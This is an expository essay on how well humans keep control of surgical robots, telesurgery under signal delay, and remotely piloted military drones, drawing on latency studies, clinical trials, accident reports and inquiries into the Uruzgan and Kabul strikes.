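Surgeons will probably first give up continuous control of tasks that require little surgical judgment, and moving the camera is a strong candidate. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, published in September 2026, describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in live tests. Compared with a human assistant, it improved the picture and reduced the workload. If the camera points the wrong way, the surgeon sees the problem at once and can stop cutting until it is fixed.

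A robot that cuts leaves far less time for correction. The rabbit system's controller let its instruments move at up to 50 millimeters per second. If a surgeon needs half a second to notice an error and react, an instrument at that speed has moved 25 millimeters, and a human bile duct is only a few millimeters wide. The surgeon's authority to take over does little to protect the patient in that half second. Slowing the robot would make supervision more effective but lengthen operations that already take longer than ordinary laparoscopy.

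The surgeon would also have to stay good at an operation that the robot normally performs. Surgeons need several hundred robotic gallbladder removals to match the results of laparoscopy, so one who only watches the clipping and cutting may never get enough practice to take over safely. Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual work would help, but unlike practice in a simulator, it involves real patients. If the robot eventually becomes safer than the surgeon, hospitals will have to expose some patients to a higher risk so that surgeons can keep their skills.

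## Surgery over long distances and the effect of signal delay

In ordinary robotic surgery, a cable connects the surgeon's console to the robot's arms a few meters away. In telesurgery, or remote surgery, a telecommunications network replaces the cable, and the surgeon may be in another city or on another continent. The surgeon still controls every movement of the instruments and makes the same decisions. But the surgeon's commands and the returning images both arrive slightly late, which makes telesurgery a good test of how much delay direct control can tolerate.

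### Where the delay comes from

Five things happen between a movement of the surgeon's hand and the sight of its effect:

1. The console measures the movement and sends a command across the network.
2. The robot's motors move the instrument.
3. A camera films the result, and an encoder compresses the video.
4. The network carries the video back.
5. A decoder unpacks the video, and a screen displays it.

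Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 28 milliseconds to reach a hospital 2,800 kilometers away and return. Over shorter distances, handling the video usually takes longer than sending it. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports a test between hospitals 150 kilometers apart. The round trip on the better network took 4 milliseconds, but 92 milliseconds passed between the camera filming an event and the screen showing it. In *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 38 milliseconds for the network round trip, 20 for encoding and decoding, and 21 for display. These add up to about 80 milliseconds, not counting the time the robot takes to move.

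Suppose the total signal delay is 200 milliseconds and an instrument is moving at 20 millimeters per second. The instrument travels 4 millimeters before the surgeon sees the effect of a command. If the surgeon tries to stop it at the edge of a blood vessel, it overshoots by that distance, plus whatever distance it covers while the surgeon reacts. Part of the delay passes before the screen shows the instrument at the edge, and the rest passes while the stop command travels to the robot. To limit the overshoot from delay alone to 1 millimeter, the surgeon has to slow down to 5 millimeters per second or give the command early.

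Surgeons who do neither will overshoot, correct and overshoot again, much like Bainbridge's inexperienced plant operators. According to *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*, a small delay does not disrupt the approach to a target, but a longer one makes the approach oscillate, so the task takes longer.

### The Lindbergh operation

On September 7, 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, France, in an operation named after Charles Lindbergh. The surgeons had practiced on six pigs, according to CancerNetwork. Scientific American's *First Complete Trans-Atlantic Robotic Surgery* reported that these practice operations led them to consider any delay above 330 milliseconds too risky.

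*Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) describes how the surgeons were connected to the robot. They worked in a telecommunications company's office in Manhattan because most hospitals lacked the network they needed. The company reserved a fiber-optic connection of 10 megabits per second for them and kept an identical line as backup. Commands to the robot had priority over other data. The signals traveled more than 14,000 kilometers there and back, with a constant delay of 155 milliseconds and no lost data. About half of the delay came from network travel, according to *Fiber-optics make telesurgery first* (2002), and the rest came from coding and converting the video. An instrument moving at 20 millimeters per second would have traveled about 3 millimeters during the 155-millisecond delay. Jacques Marescaux, who led the team, told Science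 News that he could not see any delay (*Oceans apart, but surgery succeeds*).

The team in Strasbourg inflated the patient's abdomen, set up the robot's arms, made the openings for the instruments, held tissue out of the way and applied the clips. The surgeons in New York separated the gallbladder, its duct and its artery from the surrounding tissue, and the two teams agreed by telephone when to apply the cauterizing current. A surgeon at the bedside then removed the gallbladder. CancerNetwork reports that two surgeons in Strasbourg were also ready to stop the robot if anything went wrong.

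The gallbladder removal took 54 minutes, including about ten spent changing instruments. The patient left the hospital after 48 hours and returned to normal activities within two weeks. The three surgeons in New York each gave the operation ten out of ten for safety, but one success, rated by the surgeons who performed it, is evidence only that such an operation is possible.

Canadian surgeons soon tried to make long-distance surgery routine. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* describes 21 operations, reported in 2003, between a university in Hamilton, Ontario, and a hospital in North Bay, about 400 kilometers away. No major complications occurred during surgery. The delay was 135 to 140 milliseconds, almost as long as the delay across the Atlantic, so very little of it can have come from distance.

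### Experiments with added delay

In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), researchers added delays of 0 to 1,000 milliseconds, in random order, to a robotic simulator on which sixteen medical students dissected tissue and drove a needle. The students did not know how long each delay was. Completion time, instrument movement and errors all increased with the delay. Every student judged delays of up to 300 milliseconds safe, between 66 and 75 percent accepted 400 to 500 milliseconds, and fewer than 20 percent accepted 800 or more. These judgments are lenient because the students were using a simulator and could not injure a patient.

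In *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance*, Perez, Xu and colleagues (2016) gave each of 37 surgeons one delay between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. On the final attempt, the exercises took an average of 156 seconds with a delay of 100 milliseconds and 311 seconds with a delay of 500. Errors increased significantly only at delays of 500 milliseconds or more, and few surgeons finished the exercises with delays above 700. On their first attempt, with no delay, the surgeons had averaged 207 seconds. The 100-millisecond group was faster than that, probably because they had practiced, so the experiment does not show that a delay of 100 milliseconds is harmless.

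A real patient also moves, because of breathing, the heartbeat and the bowel. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, imitated this with a platform that slid back and forth 12 times a minute. Thirty-four people, from medical students to senior surgeons, performed four tasks on it. Moving rings from one set of rods to another with both hands took 41 seconds with no delay, 47 seconds with a delay of 70 milliseconds and 59 seconds with 150. Mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers proposed a limit of 100 milliseconds, far stricter than the students' 300.

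The proposed limits differ partly because the researchers looked at different things. In the last two experiments, people slowed down well before they made more mistakes, and Nankaku and colleagues suggest that they gave up speed to avoid errors. A surgeon can work slowly while separating tissue, but slowing down is riskier when an artery is bleeding.

Long delays harm even careful work. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* reports a suturing test in which tissue tore in 2 of 15 stitches with a delay of 600 milliseconds and in 7 of 15 with a delay of 900. Software that used a predictive model to compensate for the delay reduced the number of stitches with tears to 0 at 600 milliseconds and 3 at 900.

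### Variable delay and lost data

Surgeons can learn to allow for a constant delay, and those in Perez's experiment tended to improve between their first and second attempts with one. Jitter, or variation in the delay, makes this much harder. If a command takes effect after 100 milliseconds once and 300 the next time, an instrument moving at 20 millimeters per second travels 2 millimeters before responding the first time and 6 the second, and the surgeon cannot know which to expect.

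Engineers can smooth out jitter by holding early data in a buffer until the late data arrive. This makes the delay constant, but as long as the longest delay the buffer allows for. *SURGNET* (Natarajan and Ganz, 2009) combined an adjustable buffer with software that predicts missing packets, the small units in which networks send data. Tests showed a clear improvement, but predictions can be wrong, and they become less accurate as the gap gets longer.

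Gaps can be long because packets tend to disappear in bursts. Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, explain that these bursts can come from interference on hospital Wi-Fi or from congestion on mobile networks, where they may last hundreds of milliseconds. Their console sends about 1,000 commands a second, so losing one hardly matters, but a 300-millisecond burst removes about 300 in a row. If the connection fails for longer, a telesurgery system normally stops the robot. This prevents stray movements, but the instrument may be gripping tissue when it stops, and a stopped robot cannot control bleeding.

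Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, asked eight clinicians and eight engineering students to steer a wire through a transparent model of the arteries to the head. When the network lost 5 percent of packets, 87.5 percent of attempts still succeeded, but all eight clinicians called the conditions unacceptable. In a preliminary test with too little bandwidth, the video froze, which made the task impossible. The one-way network delay was set at only 15 milliseconds in both cases. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on steering wires into heart arteries, in which adding up to a second of delay did not significantly change completion time. Operators probably advance a wire slowly enough to wait for the picture. A safe limit in milliseconds is therefore of little use unless it specifies the task and the quality of the connection.

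### Remote surgery compared with local surgery

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the first randomized trial of remote surgery. The researchers recruited 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals who needed a cancerous prostate or a kidney tumor removed, and randomly assigned them to robotic surgery by a surgeon in the same hospital or in another city. Nine patients withdrew, mostly because they lacked confidence in the Chinese-made robot or in telesurgery.

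All 32 remote operations succeeded, which meant, among other things, that no local surgeon had to take over. Of the 31 local operations, 30 succeeded. In the other case, equipment crushed a cable before the patient was under anesthesia, and the team postponed the surgery by three days. The typical remote operation took 152 minutes and the typical local one 135, a difference that chance could explain. Surgeons reported a lighter workload when operating remotely, but the researchers suspect bias because the surgeons knew which kind of operation they were doing.

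The trial's main result was that remote surgery was "non-inferior", but the researchers had decided in advance to accept a success rate up to ten percentage points lower, which is a generous margin for surgery. Even if the true failure rate were 9 percent, 32 operations in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty.

Reports without a comparison group also describe smooth operations. Tai and colleagues studied the same two procedures with the same model of robot. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations between Asia and the Middle East, and *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes a hysterectomy in Belgium.

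| Source | Remote patients | Distance | Average delay | Local takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai and colleagues | 18 | 450–2,200 km | 17–53 ms, network only | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms, network only | 0 |
| *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* | At least 5 | 28,000 km there and back | 164 ms in four cases | 0 |
| *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* | 1 | About 20 km | 20 ms | 0 |

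On the longest of these routes, light would take about 140 milliseconds to travel through the fiber, so better equipment could not shorten the 164-millisecond delay much. This delay exceeds the limit that Nankaku and colleagues proposed, although the surgeons reported no effect on any step of the operations.

### What the safe operations depended on

Wang and colleagues excluded 309 of the 381 patients they screened. They accepted only people aged 18 to 80 who were not severely overweight and had no serious heart disease. All the operations were planned in advance, and every surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic operations.

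The networks were chosen just as carefully. The trial used dedicated lines with a backup, and engineers inspected them before each operation. Tai and colleagues had three connections (a dedicated line, commercial broadband and a 5G mobile network) and could switch between them without interruption. The Belgian team used a standard connection, but over a much shorter distance.

Both Chinese studies also placed a second console near the patient, with a surgeon ready to take control. In Belgium, the remote surgeon felt slightly less in control than usual, but a standby surgeon at the bedside made up for this.

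Nobody had to take over, which is encouraging but does not show that remote surgery can do without the second surgeon. Even if the 50 Chinese remote operations had the 3 percent malfunction rate that hospitals have reported for ordinary robotic surgery, there would be roughly a one in five chance of seeing no malfunction. The second console controls the same robot arms as the first. The second surgeon can therefore take over if the line fails, but if the arms fail, someone at the bedside has to finish the operation without them.

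Because no takeover happened, the studies also can't show how well one would go in an emergency. The standby surgeon has an advantage over the operators Bainbridge worried about, because he or she has watched the whole operation and knows the patient's anatomy and what remains to be done. But standing by for two hours or more strains attention and gives the surgeon no practice.

### Extending scarce expertise

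Telesurgery can spare patients a journey. In 2026 a surgeon at The London Clinic operated on a man 2,400 kilometers away in Gibraltar, the first such operation by a UK hospital (The London Clinic, 2026). Fox News reports that the patient, who had prostate cancer, had been planning to travel to London for surgery.

But the patient's hospital needs a capable surgeon on standby, so each remote operation occupies two surgeons. Telesurgery therefore brings specialist skill to places that already have general surgical skill, and it does not increase the number of operations a specialist can perform in a day. Places with no surgeon gain little unless they accept the risk of having no backup.

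They are also likely to have the worst connections. The hardest conditions in Chen's experiment imitated a high-orbit satellite link of the kind that serves some rural communities in Africa, with a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, jitter and lost data. Success fell to 78 percent, from 94 percent on a good regional network, and the average attempt took 50 percent longer. Marescaux and colleagues ruled out such satellites for surgery in 2002, though they thought satellites in low orbits might work. In *Effects of latency on telesurgery*, Rayman, Primak and colleagues did find surgery over a satellite link feasible with a delay of about 600 milliseconds, but only in laboratory experiments.

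Delay also reduces a specialist's advantage over less experienced surgeons. In Nankaku's experiment, the five senior robotic surgeons working with a 100-millisecond delay were no faster than students and junior doctors who had never led an operation but worked without delay. However, the tasks tested dexterity, and a surgeon's judgment about where to cut does not depend on a fast connection.

This favors arrangements that give the local surgeon an active role. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight trainees operated on pigs with eight experienced advisers, who could take control from a second console. The advisers tended to give lower ratings when the delay was 150 milliseconds or more. For delays of 800 milliseconds and above, the 2014 simulator study recommended telementoring, in which the expert gives advice and leaves the instruments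 to someone at the bedside. The expert's role is then closer to supervising than steering, and supervising is the only kind of control possible when a signal takes minutes to arrive, as it does between Earth and Mars.

The case for full remote control is strongest when the alternative is treatment that comes too late. Surgeons can treat some strokes by removing the clot with instruments passed through the arteries, but the benefit declines with every hour of delay. Chen and colleagues report that only 4.4 percent of stroke patients in the UK receive this treatment, although about 15 percent are eligible. Many would first have to travel from a local hospital to a specialist center. A distant specialist who could start at once might save hours despite a signal delay of a fraction of a second, and that could justify a higher rate of technical failure. But if the connection fails while the instruments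 are inside an artery, someone at the local hospital still has to know how to withdraw them safely.

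## Remotely piloted military aircraft

Since the early 2000s, crews in the United States have flown armed aircraft over Afghanistan, Iraq and other countries, using satellite links with a longer delay than most surgeons would accept. The best known are the Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, and its larger successor, the Reaper, also called the Predator B. The American company General Atomics built both. Shneiderman counts military drones among his tele-bots, but they are a harder case for his argument than surgical robots, because they fly themselves for long periods between commands and because the people in charge of a flight may be spread across several places.

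### Who controls a flight

A pilot and a sensor operator sit side by side in a ground control station. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator points the camera and, during a strike, keeps a laser on the target for the missile to follow. An intelligence coordinator passes messages between the crew and analysts, who may be watching the same video from another state. A commander outside the station, such as the leader of the troops the aircraft is supporting, normally decides whether to strike, though the pilot can refuse to fire.

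An autopilot holds the aircraft's altitude, speed and heading and can fly it from one waypoint to the next, so the pilot supervises for most of a flight. In Shneiderman's time frames, the autopilot has control on a scale of seconds, the pilot minutes and the commander hours. But people choose the target, give the order and pull the trigger, which puts the use of force near the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. After a laser-guided missile is launched, the sensor operator can still steer it away by moving the laser, if someone notices a mistake in the seconds before it hits.

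The aircraft fit Shneiderman's claim better than the da Vinci does, because the flying is highly automated and people still make the most important decision.

### Satellite delay and landing

The communications satellites that carry the crew's commands orbit about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. A command goes up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video makes the same trip in reverse, so the signals travel at least 144,000 kilometers, which takes almost half a second. Encryption, video compression and relays on the ground lengthen the delay to roughly one to two seconds.

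At high altitude, the delay is a nuisance that the autopilot mostly hides, but near a runway it is dangerous. An aircraft landing at 100 knots covers about 50 meters every second, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds it travels about 75 meters before the pilot sees the effect of a command. A late picture can lead pilots to overcorrect, as it can surgeons, and a pilot who overcorrects for a gust while landing has no spare height in which to recover.

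The Air Force dealt with this by using two crews. One worked near the runway and flew the takeoff over a direct radio link, which has almost no delay but reaches only as far as the horizon. Once the aircraft had climbed, this crew handed it to the second crew in the United States, then took it back for the landing. This required an extra crew at every airfield and two handovers per mission.

Automatic landing removes the need for the local pilots. Onboard software measures the aircraft's position and corrects its path many times a second, without waiting for a signal from the ground. The US Army adopted automatic takeoff and landing early for its Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, while Air Force pilots went on landing by hand. The Air Force later gave its Reapers the same ability, and in the early 2020s it began to launch and land some of them by satellite. People at the airfield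 still have to fuel and arm the aircraft. The distant pilot now supervises takeoffs and landings, which signal delay had made impractical to steer remotely, but loses practice at flying them by hand, a loss that worried Bainbridge.

### When the link fails

A Predator or Reaper that stops receiving commands follows a route that its crew loaded in advance. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents, described the procedure for a Predator B that patrolled the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the aircraft would act in this order:

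1. It turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds, unless it was already close to its assigned altitude or above it.
2. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away.
3. It followed a series of waypoints while the crew tried to restore the link.
4. If they failed, it kept flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route, because it could not land by itself.

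No one controls the aircraft during these steps, but people chose all of them beforehand, and the safety of anyone living below depends on how well they chose. The border agency and a contractor had checked whether the route avoided populated areas only by comparing the waypoints with pictures on a public satellite website, some of which were up to three years old.

The aircraft also had a backup link through the Iridium satellite network. The pilot could use it to change the autopilot's altitude, speed and heading settings, but not to steer directly. A poor connection is enough for this because the autopilot, like a thermostat, needs few commands.

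### Accident rates and combat losses

Early Predators crashed often. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) reports that the Air Force lost 14.2 of them per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to fiscal 2005. It lost 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft over the same number of hours. By the early 2010s, the Predator had averaged 7.58 serious accidents per 100,000 hours over its service life and the Reaper 4.58, according to Air Force figures. Serious accidents include some that don't destroy the aircraft, and the Predator's lifetime figure includes its worst early years, so its safety had probably improved by more than the drop from 14.2 to 7.58 suggests.

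Accident rates for drones and crewed aircraft are hard to compare. Drones fly long missions, and the border agency's Predator B had averaged about ten hours per flight. Takeoff and landing are among the riskiest parts of flying, and long flights involve fewer of them per hour, so hourly rates tend to make drones look safer than they are. On the other hand, designers accept a single engine and fewer backup systems more readily when nobody is on board, so some of the gap must come from that choice and not from remote control. The definition of a serious accident has also changed. The cost threshold was $1 million in the mid-2000s, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* gives it as $2.5 million, though the destruction of an aircraft counts whatever the cost.

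Combat losses should be counted separately, because a slow aircraft can be shot down while under perfect control. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counted at least 35 Reapers lost over several years. Sixteen were lost over Iran, seven to the Houthis in Yemen, and the other 12 in accidents that Air Force reports had recorded since 2021.

By August 2026, US losses of Reapers in the war with Iran had risen to at least 45, about a quarter of the fleet, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). One official said that some of the 45 had crashed after their communication links failed, but did not say how many or why the links failed. Without the cause, it is hard to classify these crashes as combat losses, which they were if an enemy jammed the links, or as accidents due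 to broken equipment. Such accidents could not have happened in the same way to an aircraft with a pilot on board.

### Human error in the accident files

In 2003 a US Defense Department study attributed 17 percent of drone accidents to human error, and other estimates ranged from 34 to 51 percent, according to Aviation Today (2005). Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable then reexamined 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 across the US Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps. They included any accident that caused more than $20,000 of damage. Their 2005 Air Force report, published as a journal article the next year, identified human factors in 133 cases, or 60.2 percent.

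Their method partly explains the higher figure. They used a classification system that starts with the operator's mistake and works back through working conditions and supervision to decisions by the organization. A badly designed console or a gap in training therefore counts as a human factor, even if an earlier investigator would have blamed the equipment. Skill-based errors were more common in the Air Force, and rule violations were more common in the Army. A percentage for all military drones combines small and large aircraft and different kinds of crew, so it is a poor guide to any particular system.

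In an Air Force study reported by FlightGlobal, mechanical failure explained 12 of 15 serious Predator accidents between 1997 and 2003, while human factors explained 12 of 15 between 2004 and 2006. The total accident rate more than halved between the two periods, so mechanical accidents per flight hour fell by at least seven-eighths. Crew mistakes made up most of the remaining accidents because engineers had fixed many of the aircraft's faults, not necessarily because crews had become careless.

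Some of those mistakes were partly due to design. In August 2006 a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada tried to retract a Predator's landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and turned off the engine. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* attributed the crash, which did $1.4 million of damage, to the pilot. A switch that stops the engine in flight is an obvious place for the kind of interlock Shneiderman recommends. Technical failure was still the largest cause of remotely piloted aircraft accidents in the years after 2008, and the Reaper that crashed in the Mediterranean in 2024 had lost its propeller.

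### The crash near Nogales

On April 25, 2006, the border agency's Predator B crashed in the Arizona desert near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, but injured nobody. A General Atomics pilot working under contract was flying it from an Army airfield at Sierra Vista over a direct radio link, so satellite delay did not contribute to the crash.

The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally used the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Both had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

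| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Shuts off the fuel and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. This setting was harmless until the camera console took over flying the aircraft, when it became a command to stop the engine. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers before switching consoles, and required a pilot in each seat.

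The first console's screen went blank that night, then came back with its data frozen. The pilot decided to switch to the second console. He told investigators that he was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and did not match the levers. The recorders captured what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 3:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position |
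| 3:33:01 | An engine warning appears on the pilot's display |
| 3:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 3:34:11 | The aircraft begins a left turn |
| 3:35:03 | All data and video from the aircraft stop |

The warning was on the display for two minutes, while the pilot had his hands on the controls that could reopen the fuel valve. The engine could restart automatically, but only with the lever forward. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and the technician beside him thought it meant the backup satellite link had been lost.

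The technician remembered the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. The two men switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link routine and climb to a safe height, which would have been sensible if the pilot had been right about the problem. Without engine power, the aircraft could only glide down, and it soon dropped below the reach of the radio. An instructor arrived shortly after the transmitter went off, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong position, but by then nobody could send a correction.

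The backups also failed together, because the aircraft shut down electrical equipment to save its battery when the engine stopped. This equipment included the Iridium link and the transponder, which reports the aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. The automatic ignition could not work without the Iridium system. Controllers expected the aircraft to follow the same path as on earlier lost-link flights, so they closed the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground. They asked the pilot where the aircraft was, but he did not know.

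The pilot in this accident had complete authority over the aircraft but almost no effective control. Nothing prevented him from moving the lever, and no computer overruled him. But he lacked situation awareness and misread the state of the aircraft, so the actions he took to save it removed his last means of recovering it.

The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The border agency had approved him to fly this model only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The pilot had 519 hours on the original Predator, whose console had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training records listed handovers in the air among the exercises he had not completed.

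The board also blamed maintenance and supervision. Many people could have prevented the accident before the pilot had to act, and they had more time than he did. A log recorded 16 console freezes in the four and a half months before the crash, with no explanation of their causes. Before takeoff that evening, the first console twice failed to connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped the processor cards of the two consoles, after which both connected and the flight went ahead.

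Some of the board's 22 recommendations would give people more help, and others would make the machine less dependent on them. The board asked for a backup pilot, better emergency training and warnings ordered by urgency. It also wanted General Atomics to make accidental engine shutdowns impossible, and asked for a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link, perhaps by having the aircraft do it. A console that could not take over until the levers matched would have given the pilot more control over the flight by removing his freedom to make this mistake.

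### The Uruzgan strike

Shneiderman also bases his case for human control on judgment and responsibility. Two strikes on civilians test that case, because people made every important decision in both.

On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours, starting before dawn. American special forces were operating some miles away with Afghan troops, and their commander feared an attack. He relied on the crew's reports of what the video showed. Analysts in Florida who were also watching sent messages mentioning children, but the crew questioned these sightings and described the group as mostly men of fighting age. The commander approved a strike, and helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing as many as 23 civilians.

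Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, concluded that the ground commander had not understood who was in the vehicles or where they were heading. He called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had played down signs that the travelers were harmless. He also criticized command posts for failing to give the commander the analysis he needed. Six officers in Afghanistan received reprimands or lesser admonishments.

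The geographer Derek Gregory, who studied the inquiry's records, objects to treating the strike mainly as the failure of a crew in Nevada. Many people in many places helped interpret the video, and the crew's strong sense of duty to the American troops inclined them to see a threat. Gregory places the fault in how the whole network saw and talked about the people on the screen. His explanation is compatible with McHale's findings, but it implies a different remedy. Replacing a careless crew would not help much if another crew, with the same worries and receiving the same messages, would probably see the same thing.

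The analysts served as a human check and raised the right doubt, but the people who relayed it had already decided what they were looking at, so the commander received a weakened version. Time pressure was not the main problem, since the crew watched for hours and the satellite delay of a second or two made no difference to what they concluded.

### The Kabul strike

On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and American forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a car of that kind. Operators had followed the Toyota for about eight hours and mistaken its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for a militant loading explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organization. The missile killed him and nine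 members of his family, including seven children.

General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US military officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the error in September, after The New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi had spent the day doing his ordinary work and had probably been loading water containers.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the case and called it an honest mistake. He found confirmation bias (the tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief), communication failures and errors in carrying out procedures. He found no violation of the law, including the law of war. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended giving someone on the strike team the job of challenging the others' conclusions. In December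 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

Steven Kwon, who ran the aid organization, condemned the review as inadequate and asked how the military could kill ten people without holding anyone to account. The New York Times later sued and obtained military records showing that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. These records make the delay in admitting the mistake harder to excuse, though they do not contradict Said's finding about what the team believed before it fired.

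Human control did not ensure good judgment in either case, and the military handled responsibility very differently in each. After Uruzgan, it could identify individual officers and their specific failures of duty. After Kabul, it acknowledged responsibility as an institution but decided that no individual deserved punishment. That may be fair to people who made an honest mistake under great pressure, but it weakens the argument that keeping people in charge ensures that someone will answer for the harm. Machines cannot be guilty, as Shneiderman says, but when a long chain of people is involved, each person's contribution can also be too small to establish guilt.

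Neither inquiry can establish how often human judgment prevents such deaths, because investigators study the strikes that killed the wrong people and nobody investigates when a pilot holds fire after seeing a child. The cases also don't show that software would have chosen better, since a program classifying the same video might have missed the same child. Said's remedy addresses the actual weakness by giving one person a reason to look for evidence against the strike, whereas another approver would probably have accepted what everyone else believed.

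### Boredom, fatigue and strain

Most missions involve no strike, and crews may watch one building for days. In an Air Force study of Predator crews on rotating shifts in the mid-2000s, 92 percent reported moderate to total boredom.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the effect with colleagues in an experiment. Thirty volunteers each spent four hours supervising several simulated drones from one console. The drones flew themselves, while the volunteers told them where to search, labeled the targets they found and authorized attacks on hostile ones. The researchers kept these tasks infrequent and filmed the volunteers to see when their attention wandered.

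The person with the best score paid the most attention, but the next-best performers were distracted about 30 percent of the time by phones, books or snacks. Despite the usual advice to keep watching, some distraction may help people stay alert through a dull shift, provided they return to the screen when they are needed. The experiment had no group with a busier task, so it could not measure how much boredom itself hurt performance, and the laboratory volunteers were not responsible for anyone's life. Still, the results make it doubtful that an ordinary person will monitor an automated system through four quiet hours simply because it is their job.

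Keeping watch around the clock also takes many people. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that the Air Force needed at least 168 people, including maintenance and intelligence staff, to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Air Force had too few drone pilots to assign ten to each continuous patrol, the number it preferred. Removing the pilot from the aircraft did not save labor, and the shortage meant longer hours for the remaining pilots.

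Studies have found less psychological harm among drone operators than many popular accounts suggest. In a 2014 paper, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. Comparable estimates for troops returning from deployment ranged from 10 to 18 percent. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments.

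A diagnosis can end a flying career, so pilots have a reason to hide such problems, and the medical records probably understate them. The anonymous survey is more reliable, though it excluded operators who had left because of distress. Operators often blamed their stress on understaffing, long hours and changing shifts. A commander could relieve those pressures without changing who controls the aircraft.

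### One crew for several aircraft

The obvious way to reduce the number of pilots needed is to have each one control several aircraft. In the mid-2000s the Air Force tried a ground station from which one pilot could control up to four Predators, with a separate sensor operator for each. This arrangement works well when the aircraft are traveling to a distant area or circling over a quiet one, but poorly during a strike, when the pilot has to concentrate on a single aircraft. The Air Force did not adopt it as the normal way to fly.

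How many aircraft a pilot can handle depends on how long each can fly well unattended and how long each interruption lasts. Suppose a pilot has four aircraft and each needs full attention 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will then need attention at once about 1.4 percent of the time, or 20 minutes in a day of continuous flying. If each needs attention 20 percent of the time, this rises to 18 percent.

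Even the lower figure is optimistic, since the needs of aircraft in the same area are not independent. A storm or a jammed satellite link can put all four in trouble at once. A spare pilot who takes over one of them must first find out what it is doing. Bainbridge described this situation, and the pilot near Nogales failed in it. How well sharing pilots works therefore depends on the arrangements for giving an aircraft its own pilot when it needs one.

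### Jamming and onboard autonomy

An enemy can stop the pilot from controlling a drone by jamming its radio link. The older response is a lost-link routine, which flies the drone home along a planned route, but a drone that turns back whenever it is jammed is of little use in a war. The drone also needs to know its position to follow the route, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation too.

One solution is a link that is harder to jam. In Ukraine, both sides fly small drones that unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them, so the pilot can keep steering for the whole flight. The cable limits the range to tens of kilometers and would be impractical for a Reaper. Otherwise, designers have to leave more decisions to the onboard software. A drone may navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps, or keep following a target that its operator selected before the signal failed.

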